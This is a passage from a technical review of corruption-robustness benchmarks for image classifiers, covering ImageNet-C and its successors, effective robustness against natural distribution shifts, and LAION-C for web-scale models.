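| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 67.9 |
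| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 30.6 |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8 | 39.2 | 43.3 | 39.8 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 74.3 |
| Brown noise | 37.5 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 35.2 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 46.1 | 56.9 | 49.8 |
| Sparkles | 32.4 | 32.3 | 35.0 | 32.9 |

(A second table in the same paper swaps the labels for sparkles and inverse sparkles. Later results by Cha and colleagues, in which inverse sparkles is much the harder of the two, agree with the labels above.)

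For DeepAugment with AugMix, the first three rows account for 85% of the total gain. The average gain is 9.4 points, but the median is only about 3.4. Blue noise may not count as unfamiliar. Mintun and colleagues note that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and that the large distance between the two may be a failure of their measure. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored within 0.2 points of ordinary training, while AugMix would still have led it by about three points.

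ImageNet-C-bar includes patterns that few cameras produce, such as checkerboards and concentric waves, so it is better evidence of how far a gain extends to other corruptions than of accuracy in a particular use. The smaller CIFAR-10 version includes a more realistic fault, the coloured fringes that some lenses leave around objects. Patch Gaussian raised the error on those images from 42.9% to 59.5%, while AugMix lowered it to 19.2%. Patch Gaussian still lowered the average error over the ten corruption types from 27.1% to 23.8%, so a user who saw only the average would have missed the increase on fringed images.

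### Overlapping scores and hidden parts of the image

Laugros and colleagues judge similarity by training networks instead of comparing features. They start with a robustness score, the share of its clean accuracy that a model $m$ keeps under a corruption $c$:

$$R^m_c=\frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

To compare corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train one network, $m_1$, with $c_1$ as augmentation, another, $m_2$, with $c_2$, and a standard network with neither. The overlapping score is

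$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{standard}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{standard}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{standard}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{standard}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested corruption itself. The score is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 if training on either gives no protection against the other.

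In the blur experiments of Vasiljevic and colleagues, for example, training on camera shake gave 82% of the protection against strong defocus that training on defocus gave, measured by top-5 accuracy. Training on defocus gave 60% of the protection against camera shake that training on camera shake gave. The overlapping score is the average of the two, 0.71. The average can hide a difference between the two directions, and the cut-off at zero also hides cases where training on one corruption lowers accuracy on the other.

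Laugros and colleagues needed 30 trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor to compute the scores for all 15 corruption types, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave very similar results, so a tester may not need to recompute the scores for every architecture.

They then looked for corruptions that did not overlap with any of the 15, and found two. Border replaces the outer 10 to 45 pixels of the image with one random value, which hides 17% to 64% of a 224-pixel image. Obstruction covers a randomly placed square, 50 to 120 pixels wide, in the same way. The next table gives corruption errors as percentages of AlexNet's.

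| ResNet-50 training | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53 | 63 |
| AugMix | 50 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet with ordinary images | 56 | 69 |
| ANT | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four methods that improve results on ImageNet-C do worse here than ordinary training. DeepAugment does worst. Lower general accuracy is an unlikely cause, because in its developers' tests DeepAugment was slightly more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on clean images. The checkerboard corruption in ImageNet-C-bar also hides parts of the picture, and the same three methods raised the error on it, while AugMix lowered it. The two results may not be fully independent, because both groups may have tested the same released networks.

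AugMix may do better because shifting and rotating a picture leaves blank areas at its edges. Mintun and colleagues offer a similar explanation for AutoAugment's good result on the checkerboard. AugMix's result matters whatever its cause, because a finger over the lens is a common fault.

### A procedure for held-out corruptions

Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to a training set and corruptions to a test set. Seen this way, the sets are tiny, with about ten operations for training and 15 corruptions for testing. Machine-learning practice with so few examples is to keep training, validation and test sets apart. The following procedure applies that practice to corruptions:

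1. List every function that alters images during training, including those that a method uses to select filters or settings.
2. Group the available corruptions by similarity, using the minimal sample distance, the overlapping score or at least a look at the pictures. Keep each group together, so that defocus blur doesn't end up in validation and Gaussian blur in the test.
3. Choose the method and all its settings on the validation corruptions alone.
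4. Compare the final training images with the test corruptions and mark any that look alike.
5. Run the test once, and publish the error for every corruption beside the average, with an ordinary network trained on the same schedule.

The four official validation corruptions include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which are too similar to the test types for step 3, and Mintun and colleagues don't expect the set to work well for this purpose. A better option is to use ImageNet-C for validation and ImageNet-C-bar for the final test, because the creators of ImageNet-C-bar chose its corruptions to be far from those in ImageNet-C. The official four can then join the tuning set, and the ImageNet-C score should be labeled a tuning result. The comparison in step 4 is still necessary, because an augmentation can resemble a corruption in ImageNet-C-bar as easily as one in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C-bar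 also stops working as a final test once researchers choose methods by their scores on it. For models trained on web-scale data, whose training images may contain many familiar corruptions, LAION-C provides a separate set.

Corrupting the images can take longer than classifying them. Mintun and colleagues report that applying one corruption at one severity can take up to about six hours on 80 processors. Testers who plan to compare several networks should therefore save the corrupted images without lossy compression and reuse them.

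### Two papers from 2026

Recent papers often report results on several test suites, but the corruptions in them are not always new to the method. In their August 2026 study of Suppress and Diversify, Yang and colleagues use four suites: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, 3D Common Corruptions and ImageNetV2-C. 3D Common Corruptions adds 12 types that take account of the scene's depth or imitate camera faults, and ImageNetV2-C applies the 15 standard types to a newer set of photographs. The table shows the mCE of ResNet-50 without and with the method.

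| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | 3D Common Corruptions | ImageNetV2-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 | 73.2 → 71.3 | 83.1 → 79.2 |
| AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 | 70.3 → 68.3 | 79.6 → 75.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 → 67.7 | 75.5 → 75.7 | 67.5 → 66.3 | 77.6 → 75.4 |
| Modern recipe | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 | 62.3 → 60.9 | 73.7 → 69.8 |

AlexNet's mCE is 100% on each suite, so only the changes are comparable across columns. On average over these four rows, the method lowers mCE by 4.2 points on ImageNet-C, 3.5 on ImageNetV2-C, 1.6 on 3D Common Corruptions and 0.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. The gain shrinks as the corruptions become less like the standard 15.

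The corrupted images used in the method's selection step probably explain part of this pattern. Yang and colleagues compared seven ways of making these images by the resulting scores on ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2-C, and chose one that changes contrast and adds noise. Both benchmarks therefore served as validation sets, and ImageNetV2-C applies the same corruptions as ImageNet-C to new photographs.

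With the modern recipe, the three noises and pixelation account for about four fifths of the total improvement on ImageNet-C. Corruption error for low contrast barely moved, from 46.3% to 45.9%, so resemblance to the selection images doesn't explain everything. Results got worse in snow, fog and bright light. Yang and colleagues give no such breakdown for the other suites. For AugMix, their average across the four suites improves from 74.4% to 71.9%, which hides a rise of 0.6 points on ImageNet-C-bar. That rise is too small to show harm, given that accuracy on ImageNet-C varied by 3.4 points across eight ResNet-18 runs with different random seeds, but there is no sign of a benefit either.

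Cha and colleagues come closer to the procedure in their October 2026 paper on merging patches in vision transformers. They don't retrain the network, so there are no augmentations for the corruptions to resemble. Their method has one main setting, an exponent that determines how strongly the merging is concentrated in the later layers. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, every value they tried raised DeiT-S's accuracy by at least 0.57 points at the main level of compression. The value they use raised it by 1.17 points, so tuning can account for only part of the gain.

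The improvement extends to other corruptions, but its size depends on the network. DeiT-S gained 0.65 points on ImageNet-C-bar and 0.76 on 3D Common Corruptions. ViT-S, a similar transformer with different training, gained 1.45 and 0.91 points, compared with 1.41 on ImageNet-C. The main results table lists only ViT-S for the two newer suites, but an appendix gives results for both networks on every corruption. DeiT-S improved on nine of the ten types in ImageNet-C-bar and lost 0.54 points on the single-frequency pattern, a net difference of 27 images out of 5,000. As an extra test, Cha and colleagues ran the four official validation corruptions and measured an average gain of 1.66 points. Choosing the exponent on those four would at least have kept the 15 test types out of the tuning.

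## Comparing synthetic corruptions with real photographs

An operator needs to know whether a better score on ImageNet-C and its successors means better results on photographs that were poor from the start or came from another source. Two studies from 2020 reached opposite conclusions, although their measurements disagree much less. Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, concluded that ImageNet-C is a good proxy for real-world robustness.

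### Effective robustness

Effective robustness, like relative mCE, is meant to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori and colleagues compare each network with ordinary networks of the same clean accuracy. If $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is a network's accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one, its effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

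where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary network with standard accuracy $x$. To estimate $\beta$, they convert each accuracy $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fit a straight line through the results of 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method.

In their example, one network's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the same shift halves an ordinary network's odds of being right. At 80% accuracy the odds are 4 to 1, so the expected result is 2 to 1, or 66.7%. At 90% they are 9 to 1, so the expected result is 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. The first network's effective robustness is then 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points, and the second's is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

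The second network is still one point more accurate on the shifted images, so it is the better choice for them. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, $\tau$, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a method is applied to a given network. A useful method has to raise both effective and relative robustness, and adversarial training often doesn't. On difficult video frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points, but they were 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50.

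### Results for 204 networks

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions, which took about a billion predictions. They list 78 ordinary networks, 86 with methods meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data, although these counts add up to 194. The synthetic tests included the ImageNet-C corruptions, both as the released image files and as versions generated in memory.

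The natural tests used unaltered images. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust contain video frames, and each provides two tests. One uses a single frame from each group of similar frames, and the other counts the network as wrong if it misclassifies any frame in the group. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

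For ordinary networks, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2 = 1.00$) and on ObjectNet nearly as well ($r^2 = 0.95$). Most robustness methods left a network on the same linear trend, and the main exceptions were some of the networks trained on more data. Accuracy on corruptions only weakly predicted which networks would do better on ImageNetV2 than the trend, with a correlation of 0.24.

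The next table breaks this down by corruption, giving the correlation between effective robustness on each synthetic test and on a natural one. The correlations exclude the ordinary networks. The data for single corruptions come from the released files.

| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
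| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| JPEG | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 |

The low correlation with ImageNetV2 is weaker evidence against ImageNet-C than it looks. Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, even the best exceeded the line by only about two points, which left little variation for any test to predict. ImageNetV2 also consists of ordinary photographs, and there is no obvious reason why robustness to noise should help with them. The size of the shift is also disputed. Networks lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributes most of the loss to statistical bias in how the set was built and puts the corrected drop at 3.6 points.

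The video frames are a fairer test of image quality, and the correlations are higher on them. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG compression raised its accuracy on the single frames of YTBB-Robust by 6.3 points, and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. The frames come from YouTube, which compresses its videos, so the network may have learned to handle compression artifacts present in the frames. Taori and colleagues do not determine the cause, and they note that the same training did not consistently help on the other natural shifts.

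A correlation across networks also doesn't mean that training on the corruption will help. An earlier study of video found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes and accuracy on neighbouring frames. Taori and colleagues attribute much of this to clean accuracy, because networks with higher clean accuracy tend to do better on both. One network in their collection was trained on changes of colour saturation. When the saturation changed, it lost 1 point of accuracy, while an ordinary network lost 12. On the worst video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

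### Blurry photographs and artistic renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues collected real photographs with blur, one of the corruptions that ImageNet-C simulates. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names with the word "blurry" and kept 1,000 images from 100 classes. The resulting dataset, Real Blurry Images, contains whatever kinds of blur the photographers produced.

Their second collection, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 classes. It leaves out classes that would be hard to tell apart in a drawing. The original ImageNet annotators were told to choose only photographs, so ordinary ImageNet training includes few such images. Most of the renditions came from Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowdworkers picked out the correct images, and graduate students checked their selections.

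The table compares results on both collections with results on ImageNet-C. All networks except the last are ResNet-50s. Apart from mCE, the numbers are error rates in percent. "Simulated blur" is the average over ImageNet-C's four blurs.

| Network or training | mCE | Simulated blur | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| Adversarial training | 94.0 | 74 | 71.6 | 68.6 |
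| Speckle noise | 68.3 | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Style transfer | 69.3 | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 65.8 | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 |
| Self-attention (CBAM) | 70.0 | 62 | 56.5 | 63.2 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 69.3 | 58 | 54.3 | 58.7 |

The networks ranked in almost the same order on simulated blur as on real blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.94, but simulated blur was a poor guide to how much a method would reduce error on real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 20 points on simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur. More of the gains from pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K collection and from using a larger network carried over to real blur, a little over 60%.

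With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the four results between 54.2% and 54.8% are effectively tied. The seven-point gain is too large to be chance, and better general accuracy can't explain it because DeepAugment with AugMix slightly raised the clean error.

On ImageNet-R, the same combination lowered the error by 10.7 points. Taori and colleagues added these networks to their collection and confirmed the gain, measuring an effective robustness of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50. They also found that DeepAugment provided no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two groups agree that this kind of augmentation helps with some natural shifts but not others.

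Hendrycks and colleagues also found that two augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, did little or nothing to help networks classify photographs from a different country. They used StreetView StoreFronts, a dataset of shop pictures sorted into 20 types of business. They trained networks on 200,000 images that a new camera system had taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, then tested them on images that differed in one factor at a time. Images from the older camera raised ResNet-50's error only from 27.2% to 28.6%, but images from France raised it to 56.7%. AugMix lowered the error on French shops to 55.4%, an improvement little larger than its gain on images like those in the training set, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Other researchers would have trouble repeating this experiment, because each version of the dataset had to be deleted after 30 days.

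DeepFashion Remixed tests whether networks can still identify clothes despite changes in the garment's size in the picture, the viewpoint, the zoom or how much of the garment is hidden. The score is mean average precision. AugMix improved ResNet-50's average score on the changed images from 55.1 to 57.3, but also improved its score on unchanged images from 77.6 to 80.4, so the gap did not shrink.

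### Do the changes have to look alike?

Mintun and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right because the two groups used different sets of changes, and gains should carry over when a network represents the synthetic and real changes similarly. They did not test this explanation on real photographs.

Much of the evidence fits the idea that gains carry over better to real photographs when the synthetic corruptions resemble the real differences. Simulated blur resembles real blur, and part of the gain carried over to blurry photographs. There was hardly any gain on photographs of French shopfronts, which differ from American ones in their architecture, a difference that none of the corruptions or augmentations imitates.

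Two comparisons in the table are more informative because their ImageNet-C scores are nearly equal. Speckle noise and style transfer gave ResNet-50 almost the same mCE, 68.3% and 69.3%, and almost the same error on real blur. On ImageNet-R, though, style transfer lowered the error by 5.4 points and speckle noise by only 1.8. Style transfer repaints the training photographs as paintings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings. AugMix and pretraining on ImageNet-21K had mCEs within half a point of each other, but AugMix lowered the ImageNet-R error by 5.0 points and pretraining by 1.1. The mCE therefore doesn't predict the error on ImageNet-R unless one also knows how the network was trained. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between robustness to corruptions and robustness to ImageNet-R among networks with robustness methods other than adversarial training or extra data, but only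 0.35 across all the methods.

Similarity between the augmentation and the test images explains other results less well. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and was 5.7 points more accurate there than its ordinary counterpart, although tiny changes to pixel values don't resemble the cartoons in that dataset. The adversarially trained network in the table did worse than the ordinary one, so the benefit depends on the version. Deleting rectangles from the training images is the augmentation that most resembles partly hiding a garment. On heavily hidden clothes in DeepFashion Remixed, it raised the score from 41.2 to 42.6, but style transfer raised it to 43.2. The difference is small, but similarity would have predicted the opposite order.

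Similarity also needs a measure because, as Becker and colleagues point out, blurs that look the same to people can still differ. The minimal sample distance compares changes using a network's features, but it averages the difference between each image and its altered copy, so it cannot be applied to Real Blurry Images, which has no sharp originals. A direct test of the explanation would need photographs of the same objects with and without each flaw, and a range of networks trained on different augmentations.

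### Adding depth to the corruptions

If resemblance matters, more realistic corruptions should predict real performance better. ImageNet-C's fog and blurs take no account of depth. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the distance to each part of the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical model:

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

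Here $R(x)$ is the clean image at pixel $x$, $A$ is the light scattered by the fog, $d(x)$ is the distance and $\beta$ sets the fog's thickness. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in effective robustness. With $\beta=0.03$ per metre, 74% of the light from an object 10 metres away gets through, and 22% from one 50 metres away.

To simulate defocus, the program divides the scene into layers by distance, keeps one sharp, blurs the others according to their distance from it and recombines the layers. To simulate motion blur, it turns the photograph into a 3D point cloud, moves a virtual camera through it, fills the gaps that open up behind nearby objects and combines the views. As a result, close objects smear more than distant ones.

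The full 3D Common Corruptions set has 20 corruptions. A few need no depth information, including a low-light effect, absent from ImageNet-C, that darkens the image before adding noise. Others light the scene with a virtual flash or move the camera until one object hides another. ImageNet photographs have no depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimate depth with the neural network MiDaS. Estimated depth isn't enough for changes of viewpoint or natural occlusion, which need a full 3D model of the scene.

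Kar and colleagues adjusted the strength of each corruption that has a counterpart in ImageNet-C so that both versions had the same average structural similarity (SSIM) to the clean images at each severity. This makes the severity levels easier to compare, though SSIM, like PSNR, measures how distorted an image is, not how hard it is to classify. The extra realism requires little computation. Depth-aware defocus took 0.87 seconds for 128 images on one graphics processor, compared with 0.54 seconds for the flat version.

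Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 ImageNet networks, from the small MobileNetV2 to ConvNeXt, without applying their own method. The networks ranked in the same order on ImageNet-C and the more realistic 3D Common Corruptions, except for one pair that had tied on ImageNet-C. The order did change on ImageNet-C-bar, whose patterns are less realistic. The ImageNet version of 3D Common Corruptions therefore adds little when choosing among such networks, although it can still reveal weaknesses to particular conditions. Kar and colleagues support their claim that 3D Common Corruptions is realistic by comparing its images with photorealistic synthetic ones. Those are also simulated, so the claim still needs to be checked against photographs.

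### Choosing more predictive corruptions

An option that takes less work is to keep the simple corruptions and select those that best predict robustness to natural shifts. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros and colleagues report that some selections predict it much better than others. This is consistent with the results of Taori and colleagues, in which brightness alone had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, more than twice that of the average over all corruptions.

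However, the best selection of corruptions depends on the target. JPEG compression was nearly useless for predicting ImageNetV2 but had a correlation of 0.80 with the worst video frames, while fog had a correlation of −0.64 with those frames. Adversarially trained networks probably account for much of this, since they handle compression and small differences between frames well but do badly in fog. With other networks, the same corruptions might predict much less.

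Picking the best of more than 40 synthetic tests after seeing the results will also find some high correlations by chance. The selected tests are more convincing if they also predict the results of networks that weren't used to choose them. Tests that do this are useful for measurement, but not necessarily for training. Networks trained on brightness changes or Gaussian blur had no substantial effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, despite the correlations.

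### Photographs from real cameras

Datasets such as ImageNet-ES avoid simulation by using a real camera and varying the light and the camera's settings. Noise, blur and exposure then come from the lens, the sensor and the camera's processing, and they occur in realistic combinations, whereas ImageNet-C applies each flaw separately. For example, a short exposure in a dim room gives a dark, noisy picture, and a longer one gives a brighter picture that may be blurred. Controlled photography can also provide the matched pairs that Real Blurry Images lacks, but someone has to set up and photograph every condition.

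Photographs from the road have no such controls but show real weather. Yang and colleagues tested Suppress and Diversify on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area, then averages over the classes. Cityscapes-C contains street scenes with simulated corruptions, while ACDC contains real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table shows how many mIoU points each network gained or lost with the method.

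| Network | Cityscapes-C | ACDC, average | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | +3.0 | +0.1 | +0.8 | −2.3 | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| PSPNet | +3.5 | +1.6 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +2.9 |
| Mask2Former | +6.3 | −0.2 | +1.0 | −1.8 | −1.5 | +1.4 |
| CCNet | +4.0 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +5.2 | −5.4 | −2.9 |
| DANet | +4.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| GCNet | +3.5 | +3.8 | +3.8 | +5.1 | +0.5 | +5.9 |

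The average gain was about 4.1 points on the simulated corruptions and 0.9 on the real photographs, and GCNet accounts for most of the gain on real photographs. Mask2Former gained the most on Cityscapes-C but lost slightly on ACDC. Yang and colleagues say the method improves most of the networks on ACDC. Four of the six did improve, but two of those gained only 0.1 points.

Fog is one of the 15 standard corruptions, and results in real fog never got worse. The average fell only in rain, by 0.4 points, and rain is not among the 15. Resemblance to the standard corruptions could explain both results, but not the average gain of 1.4 points at night, which has no counterpart among the 15 either. Chance may explain much of the pattern, because results for single conditions rise or fall by as much as five points even though all the networks build on a ResNet-50.

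In object detection, the gain was sometimes larger on real photographs than on artificially corrupted ones. The method raised the mean average precision of the Faster R-CNN detector by 0.7 points on COCO-C, a corrupted version of the COCO photographs. On real driving scenes, it raised precision by 1.6 points on rainy nights and 0.4 points at rainy dusk.

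## Testing models trained on web-scale data

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs, where heavy noise and blur are uncommon. Many newer vision models are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images from the internet. They score much better on ImageNet-C, but their training images may include the same kinds of corruption as the test.

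### ImageNet-C scores from 2019 to 2025

Orhan provided early evidence of what more data can do by comparing two ResNeXt-101 networks of the same size. One was trained only on ImageNet, while the other was trained first on about a billion Instagram images with unreliable labels and then on ImageNet.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.3 | 66.6 | 91.1 | 46.1 |
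| Instagram, then ImageNet | 82.2 | 51.7 | 65.6 | 38.8 |

The Instagram images raised clean accuracy by 2.9 points. The fall in mCE corresponds to a gain of roughly 12 points in accuracy on corrupted images, so better general accuracy explains only a small part of it. The largest Instagram network, with 829 million parameters, lowered mCE by only another six points. Hendrycks and Dietterich had given a new Instagram filter as an example of a novel corruption, and these networks had probably seen many filtered photographs.

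By August 2025, scores were far lower. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared nine models on ImageNet-C. One was their own DINOv3, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on images without labels or captions. They kept each model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output, using ImageNet's training images. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Learns from | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C (lower is better) | ObjectNet accuracy |
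|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | images | 88.4 | 19.6 | 79.0 |
| PEcore | images and text | 89.3 | 22.7 | 80.2 |
| DINOv2 | images | 87.3 | 24.1 | 66.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | images and text | 89.1 | 30.0 | 78.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | images and text | 87.9 | 33.0 | 71.9 |
| Franca | images | 84.8 | 40.0 | 54.5 |

DINOv3 had the best ImageNet-C score of the nine models, 19.6. It is unclear from the results table whether the scores are divided by AlexNet's errors. If they are, 19.6 corresponds to an average error of about 15.5%, only four points above DINOv3's clean error. The models also received images 448 or 512 pixels wide instead of the standard 224, which can change the difficulty. Their scores are therefore easier to compare with one another than with those of the 2019 networks.

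A good ImageNet-C score doesn't guarantee good results on natural shifts. In the table, DINOv2 beat SigLIP 2 by almost six points on ImageNet-C but was 12 points less accurate on ObjectNet's unusual scenes.

### Corruptions in the training data

The rule against training on the test corruptions is hard to apply to a web collection, because nobody has listed everything in it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found similar images for all four groups of corruptions: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. A model trained on this collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it has learned from such images, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle corruptions absent from its training data.

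The search doesn't show how common these images are, but they may not need to be common. If one picture in 10,000 had heavy noise, LAION-400M would contain 40,000 of them. Mintun and colleagues found that a small share of noisy training images was enough to keep the error on noise low.

The evidence about image style is more direct. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in papers from 2023 and 2024, found that LAION-400M overlaps with test sets of objects in unfamiliar styles, such as drawings. In the 2023 paper, *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?*, they removed the training images most similar to the test sets and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so the overlap explained only part of its success. These results may not apply to noise or blur. To test the effect of familiar corruptions, researchers would have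 to train the same model with and without the corrupted web images. Orhan's comparison doesn't do this, because the Instagram images also added new objects, scenes and viewpoints.

An operator who only wants a model that works in fog has no reason to care whether it learned about fog from web photographs, but this matters when someone uses the score to claim that the model will also handle corruptions nobody anticipated.

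### The six distortions in LAION-C

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test that broader claim. They looked for distortions so artificial that even a very large web collection would contain few examples. Despite its name, the dataset uses photographs from ImageNet's validation set.

| Distortion | What the program does | Change from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with part of another photograph of similar average colour | tile setting from 4 to 28 |
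| Glitched | shifts rectangular regions sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines | 4 to 20 regions, shifted by 8% to 200% of the image width |
| Vertical Lines | redraws the image as short, slanted lines | 224 to 60 columns of lines |
| Geometric Shapes | covers the image with squares, circles, stars and other shapes | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes on 16 × 16 pixel pieces of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 pieces |
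| Luminance Checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid | brightness change from 50 to between 150 and 255 |

(The description of Mosaic calls its setting the number of tiles per side, while the table of settings calls it the tile size. Only the second reading fits the results, since larger tiles hide more detail and accuracy falls at higher levels.)

Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat, chair and tool. People can choose among 16 classes much more easily than among 1,000. For each broad class, the researchers selected 273 photographs, removing any that also showed an object from another class. Applying six distortions at five levels to each photograph gives 131,040 images. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

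The evaluation covered 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of 48,000 images. In the main results, EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest accuracy, at 67.5%. ViT-H, a transformer trained on about two billion web images from LAION-2B, reached 57.3%. GPT-4o reached 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but both are 2024 models that their developers have since replaced. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 19.9%.

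### Is LAION-C less familiar than ImageNet-C?

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is further from web images than ImageNet-C is. One is based on their search of LAION-400M, which found pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C, but they report no similar search for mosaics, glitches or the other new distortions. Photo mosaics and glitch art are popular kinds of digital picture, and Li and colleagues based Glitched on a public program for making glitch effects. These two distortions may be rarer online than blur, but the search doesn't establish how rare.

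Models that do well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C do much worse on LAION-C, which Li and colleagues take as another sign that its images are less familiar. But they chose the distortions partly because models found simpler ones easy, and they set the strongest level so that either people or a ViT-B model would do no better than chance. The low scores therefore partly reflect these choices. Difficulty also doesn't show that an image is unfamiliar, since a completely black image would be harder still without being new to any model.

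The strongest of the three arguments compares features. Li and colleagues passed the images through a CLIP model and computed the FID, the same distance that researchers use to judge generated pictures. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of two image collections, and the matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the features vary, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

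The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This measure doesn't depend on classifier performance, but it compares whole collections of images, so differences in the objects shown also affect it. Li and colleagues don't report the distance for the undistorted photographs, which would show how much of the 70 comes from the distortions.

An average distance can also miss rare examples, which is why Mintun and colleagues proposed the minimal sample distance. A few thousand mosaics among two billion images might matter even if they left the FID unchanged. The three arguments make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, but they don't show that its distortions are absent from web data.

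A model can also become familiar with a distortion through its training method. Before ImageNet, EVA-G trained on about 30 million images and the second-best model, EVA02-L, on about 38 million, far fewer than ViT-H. Both learned by predicting hidden parts of images. Li and colleagues suggest that this training helps with Stickers and Geometric Shapes, which also hide parts of the image. The explanation is incomplete, since a large BEiT-v2 model trained in a similar way scored 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

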